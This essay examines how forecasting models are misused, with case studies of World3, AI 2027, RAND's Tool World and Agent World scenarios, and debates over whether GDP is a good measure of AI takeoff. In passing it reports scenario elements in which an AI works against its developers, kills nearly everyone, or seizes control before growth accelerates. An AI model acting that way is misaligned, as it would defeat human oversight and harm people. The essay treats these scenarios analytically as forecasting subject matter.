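A model's results depend on its assumptions, which people often leave out when they repeat the results. In Sytsma's simulations of a leader and a follower, the gaps closed in about a fifth of runs, a share that depended on the ranges he chose. A briefing that reported this as "RAND finds an 80% chance that the leader pulls away" would present a result of those ranges as a real-world probability. A sentence that begins "the model shows that" and doesn't state the assumptions is a warning sign of this mistake.

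Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, studies this problem in finance and economics. He calls a model a chameleon when its assumptions have a dubious connection to the real world but people apply its conclusions without enough scrutiny. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes his account of how this happens. An economist Q derives a conclusion X from assumptions that are not absurd enough to dismiss. Others write "Q shows that X", which is short for "X follows from Q's assumptions", and some readers start treating X as a plausible claim about the world. If a sceptic questions the assumptions, supporters reply that all models have unrealistic assumptions, or that X must be taken seriously until data refute it. X is then presumed true until refuted, although nobody has checked it.

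*Bank liquidity and equity* (2015) gives an example from the debate over bank regulation. The law firm Davis Polk eagerly adopted a theoretical model of banks by the economists DeAngelo and Stulz without checking it against reality. People who use a model this way can base recommendations on it until someone questions its assumptions, and then say "it's only a model."

Pfleiderer wants people to pass models through a real-world filter, comparing the assumptions with what they already know, before basing policy on them. Some economists prefer statistical tests where possible, because people using a filter may accept whatever they already believe. Nobody can test a takeoff model against past takeoffs, so evaluating one depends more on the filter. In Musgrave's terms, the filter should catch domain assumptions, which limit where a model applies, that are being treated as negligibility assumptions,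 which hold that an omitted factor has little effect. One example is the assumption that no government halts AI research.

### Ten steps at 80% each

Adding events to a scenario makes it more convincing but less probable, because each added event also has to happen. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

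If a scenario needs ten steps and each has an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11% if the steps are independent. It is 80% if the same hidden cause makes all ten happen or all ten fail. But if 80% is the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened, the answer is about 11% whether or not the steps are independent. Forecasters therefore have to say which kind of 80% they mean.

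The calculation can also mislead in the other direction, since a critic can make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing one route to it into enough steps. If five mutually exclusive routes lead to the same outcome and each has an 11% chance, the outcome has a 55% chance. A story deserves caution when readers find it persuasive as a whole but it gives no probability for any of its steps. Readers can test a scenario by asking which steps its conclusion needs and whether other routes would replace them.

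### Omissions that push the same way

Omissions do less harm when they push a result in different directions. Suppose a forecaster leaves out four factors that would each move the forecast date by one year. If each is independently as likely to move the date earlier as later, the typical total error is about two years. If all four delay the event, the error is four years. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its forecasting model, the four kinds of change it listed all moved the date later, by about five years in total.

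To check for this, a modeller can list the omissions and note which way each would push the result. If nearly all of them push the same way, the result is closer to a bound than to a best guess. The modeller should also list how long each fixed input could plausibly stay fixed, because the model doesn't support any part of a scenario dated beyond the shortest of those periods. For example, a model with a fixed stock of chips can't support a ten-year takeoff scenario.

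*The Limits to Growth* (1972) has both problems. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the book for the Club of Rome, an informal group concerned with global problems. The book is based on World3, a computer model of population, agriculture, industry, resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. World3 has about 150 equations and more than 400 constants and starting values, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012). In the standard run, nonrenewable resources run out by the middle of the twenty-first century, and industry, food and population fall steeply. If the initial resources are doubled, industry grows further, but pollution causes a collapse a few decades later.

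World3 combines coal, iron, diamonds and every other raw material into one stock, and everything from pesticides to nuclear waste into one kind of pollution. This is a strong form of vertical isolation, in which one material can't run short while another replaces it. Nordhaus (1992) adds in *Lethal Model 2* that World3 has no continuing technical progress and doesn't let abundant inputs substitute for scarce ones such as land. Both omissions push the result towards collapse. The World3 team said it had chosen the most optimistic estimate in every doubtful case, but those were estimates of quantities already in the model.

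### Adding technical progress

The best-known early rebuttal, *Models of Doom* (1973), by a group at the University of Sussex, argued that enough technical and social progress could overcome natural limits or at least delay them for a long time. Christopher Freeman, one of its editors, returned to the world model with Julien in *Malthus in, Malthus out?* (1974). The title refers to Thomas Malthus, who had argued that population growth keeps people poor, and suggests that the model's gloomy results came from its gloomy assumptions.

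Nordhaus had already criticised the approach in a 1973 paper on *World Dynamics*, a book by the engineer Jay Forrester, who designed World3's predecessor. In 1992, he reproduced the decline with a much simpler model of his own and then reversed it. In that model, labour receives 60% of income, capital 20%, and land and natural resources 10% each. The elasticity of substitution between all of them is 1. The yearly growth of output per person is then

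*g* = 1.25*h* − 0.25*n* − 0.125μ

Here *h* is the rate of technical progress, *n* is population growth and μ is the share of the remaining resources that people use each year. Population growth lowers output per person because land is fixed. The table uses Nordhaus's values of 1% for *n* and 0.5% for μ.

| Technical progress per year | Growth of output per person | Output per person after 100 years |
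|---|---|---|
| None | −0.31% | 0.73 times the start |
| 0.25% | 0 | The same |
| 1% | 0.94% | 2.6 times |
| 2% | 2.19% | 8.9 times |

Living standards rise as long as technical progress exceeds 0.25% a year, and Nordhaus puts the historical rate in developed countries at 1% to 2%. Leaving out progress of 1% a year changes output by little more than 1% after one year, but by a factor of 3.5 after a century.

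The World3 team ran sensitivity tests, such as doubling the stock of resources or doubling agricultural production. In Nordhaus's formula, doubling the resources gives a one-time 9% increase in output but leaves its growth rate unchanged, so living standards still decline. Such tests can't show what continuing progress would do. They have the same flaw as the test of the *AI 2027* forecasting model that tried only ceilings above the target.

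Nordhaus's optimistic result also depends on its assumptions. If resources are a complement to everything else, their scarcity gradually becomes the main limit on growth. In his more general model, output then grows at *h* − μ in the long run, so technical progress must exceed *n* + μ, or 1.5% a year, for living standards to keep rising. This threshold is six times the earlier one and falls within the historical range of 1% to 2%.

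General technical progress also doesn't help if pollution rises in fixed proportion to output and becomes catastrophic above some level. Nordhaus calculated that if a doubling of carbon dioxide were catastrophic and emissions per unit of output could never fall, world output could never rise more than about a quarter above its 1992 level. Only technology that reduced pollution would raise that limit. He concluded that theory alone can't decide whether growth will continue, because the answer depends on rates of progress and substitution that have to be measured. It would be less fair to call the model refuted, since he showed that the collapse depended on what the team left out but didn't show that limits are unimportant.

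### What fifty years of data can test

*The debate on World dynamics* (Forrester, Low and Mass, 1974) replied to Nordhaus's first paper. A later essay on Resilience, a sustainability website, accuses him of not understanding complex systems and says that economists expect smooth change where real systems can crash. For Nordhaus, complexity was a reason not to be confident about how a model as large as World3 behaves. He built a tiny model in which population responds to income and found that even there, output could grow steadily, oscillate or fluctuate chaotically, depending on the values of a few parameters.

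Defenders also point to data. American Scientist reports that Graham Turner compared the predictions with data for 1970 to 2000 and found a close match. An article in The Conversation argues that the study stands up well after four decades. But the steep decline in the standard run comes after 2000. A model with no collapse could have matched the same three decades, so the match supports the model's growth phase but provides little evidence about whether growth must end in collapse.

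The team's updated baseline, published in 1992, is easier to test. In it, food production per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades, while industrial production per person peaks around 2010. World food production per person has instead risen since 1994. If a defender says that the model got only the dates wrong and the shape of the curves is right, no data from before a collapse could count against it.

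Jackson (2016) makes a better case for taking the book seriously. He cites studies suggesting that production of some key resources might peak within decades, and argues that early action is vital as limits approach. His argument depends on limits being plausible and slow responses being costly, but not on the standard run being accurate.

The team often said that its graphs showed general tendencies, not predictions. But according to American Scientist, the book makes blunt statements about the future, and Forrester recommended to a congressional committee that investment in industry and food production be cut to slow population growth. This is close to Pfleiderer's chameleon. If the graphs are only illustrations, they are too weak to justify so painful a policy.

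### Speed and concentration in AI 2027

*AI 2027* gives much more explicit dates. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals. By early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. In March 2027, the company has a superhuman coder and runs 200,000 copies of it, which match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This makes algorithmic progress only four times as fast because other parts of research become bottlenecks. By September, a better system has raised the pace to about 50 times what people could manage alone, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year.

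The scenario accounts for limited compute for experiments, but it depends on a judgement about how much AI can achieve despite that limit, especially by choosing better experiments. Critics of the fast takeoff should therefore dispute the six-month step from 4 times to 50 times, rather than claim that the scenario has no bottlenecks.

The same multiplier largely determines how concentrated capability becomes. At 50 times the normal pace, a rival two months behind lacks more than eight years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress. In the story, Chinese agents narrow the gap by stealing one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027. In one of the two endings, the American government makes OpenBrain's domestic rivals hand over most of their compute, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from about 20% to 50%.

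The forecasting model for the superhuman coder contains no rivals, so it can't support the scenario's account of the lead, the theft or the transfer of compute. The scenario's writers chose these using separate estimates and judgement. Their choices may be good, but even a convincing coding forecast gives no reason to expect one dominant company. The change of leader in September 2026 shows how much the scenario depends on assuming a stable lead.

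The two endings depend on whether the company slows down after researchers find signs that the newest AI is working against them. If it keeps racing, AI eventually kills nearly everyone. If it slows down, the developers regain control, and a small group of officials and executives ends up with enormous power. The two endings make it clearer that the outcome depends on people's decisions, though both share the same fast takeoff up to that point.

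### Grading a scenario

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, the scenario predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, in mid-2025, but the best scores then were about 75%. The project later estimated that progress was at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace.

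That is a respectable record for such detailed predictions, even allowing for the project having graded its own work. But it has the same weakness as the comparison of World3 with data up to 2000. In the scenario, AI contributed only modestly to AI research in 2025, so the grades mostly measure how well the writers extrapolated existing trends. Grades for 2025, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about the later step from 4 times to 50 times.

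The grading is also a reason to write such scenarios. Specific, dated claims can be publicly shown to be wrong much sooner than a forecast that gives only a probability for a distant year. *AI 2027* also argues that describing a whole path makes people notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss. Writing that OpenBrain keeps its lead, for instance, required deciding who could steal its models and how much compute each side had. Someone modelling a single developer doesn't have to answer those questions.

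However, a vivid scenario may help bring about what it describes, which Sarma and colleagues list among the difficulties of AI forecasting. A story in which the rival is always only months behind could persuade both sides to hurry, even if its writers meant it as a warning.

### RAND's two extremes

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), which RAND published a year before its model of leaders and followers, avoids a single path by comparing two extreme scenarios for 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI makes people more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI can completely replace workers and researchers and can be copied as needed. Sytsma says that neither is a prediction and that reality may be a mixture.

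Both worlds use the same growth model, in which AI contributes to production and research. Across thousands of possible parameter values, Agent World's annual growth rate is on average 3.8 percentage points higher than Tool World's, and the median difference is 2.6 points. Tool World grows faster in about 2% of simulations, because the agents in them are inefficient and short of compute. The gap in growth depends most on how many AI agents a given amount of compute can run and how much the economy invests in compute.

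The contrast is useful because it isolates whether AI can replace people. But part of the result follows from the definitions, as Sytsma acknowledges. Growth in Tool World depends on human population growth, and Agent World removes that limit. Agent World also assumes that developers have solved the safety problem and that the transition has no major costs, so it is an upper bound on the economic benefit under those rules.

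Even a comparison of two extreme scenarios can mislead readers about the typical result. Sytsma reports that Agent World's economy is on average three to four times as large as Tool World's by 2045, though the figures vary somewhat between passages. A steady advantage of 3.8 points in annual growth would make it only about 2.1 times as large after 20 years, and the median advantage of 2.6 points would make it about 1.7 times as large. The reported average is higher, probably because a few simulations end with Agent World several orders of magnitude ahead, so it overstates the typical result.

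Sytsma also calculates that giving up Agent World would be worthwhile only if the benefits outside the model, such as safety, were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on attitudes to risk. This is a sensible use of a conditional result because it gives people who worry about safety a number to argue with. The result would become a chameleon if somebody quoted the cost of caution without mentioning that the model assumes there is no danger.

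### When GDP is the wrong yardstick

A scenario can also report a quantity that has little to do with the decision at hand. This may be happening when a model's main output is whatever is easiest to calculate or measure. The 1992 update of *The Limits to Growth* proposed a stable world with industrial output of $350 per person, which it compared with South Korea's level. Nordhaus read this as income and noted that South Korea's GDP per person was $7,190. A member of the *Limits* team replied that the figure meant consumer goods at 1968 prices, but according to Nordhaus, the model didn't include that quantity. Readers could hardly judge a proposal for how everyone should live when it was unclear what its central number measured in the real world.

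Kokotajlo argues that world GDP is a poor measure of AI takeoff. In his view, the event that matters for reducing the danger is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to influence the outcome. This could come years before or after economic growth speeds up. The two events may require different AI capabilities, and each follows its capability after a different delay.

Suppose, using invented dates, that AI able to speed up growth arrives in 2030, but businesses take five years to adopt it widely. AI able to seize control arrives in 2032 and takes only one year to do it. People then lose control in 2033, two years before growth accelerates in 2035, even though the more dangerous AI came later. An observer who waited for GDP to confirm a takeoff would have waited too long. In a narrow acceleration, where AI gets much better at research before it is useful to most businesses,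 the warning from GDP would come even later.

Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a historical comparison. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output began growing rapidly only with the Industrial Revolution. He concedes that one analogy isn't strong evidence and that other cases might support the opposite conclusion. Still, the example shows that power can shift on a huge scale while world output stays close to its old trend.

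Paul Christiano, who doubted that new technology would give anyone a decisive lead, wasn't persuaded by this argument either. He expects growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because businesses could develop and introduce AI products much faster than earlier technologies. In the example, cutting the adoption delay from five years to one would move the acceleration up to 2031, two years before people lost control. Their disagreement is therefore about the lengths of the two delays, and a model that reports only GDP growth includes neither delay.
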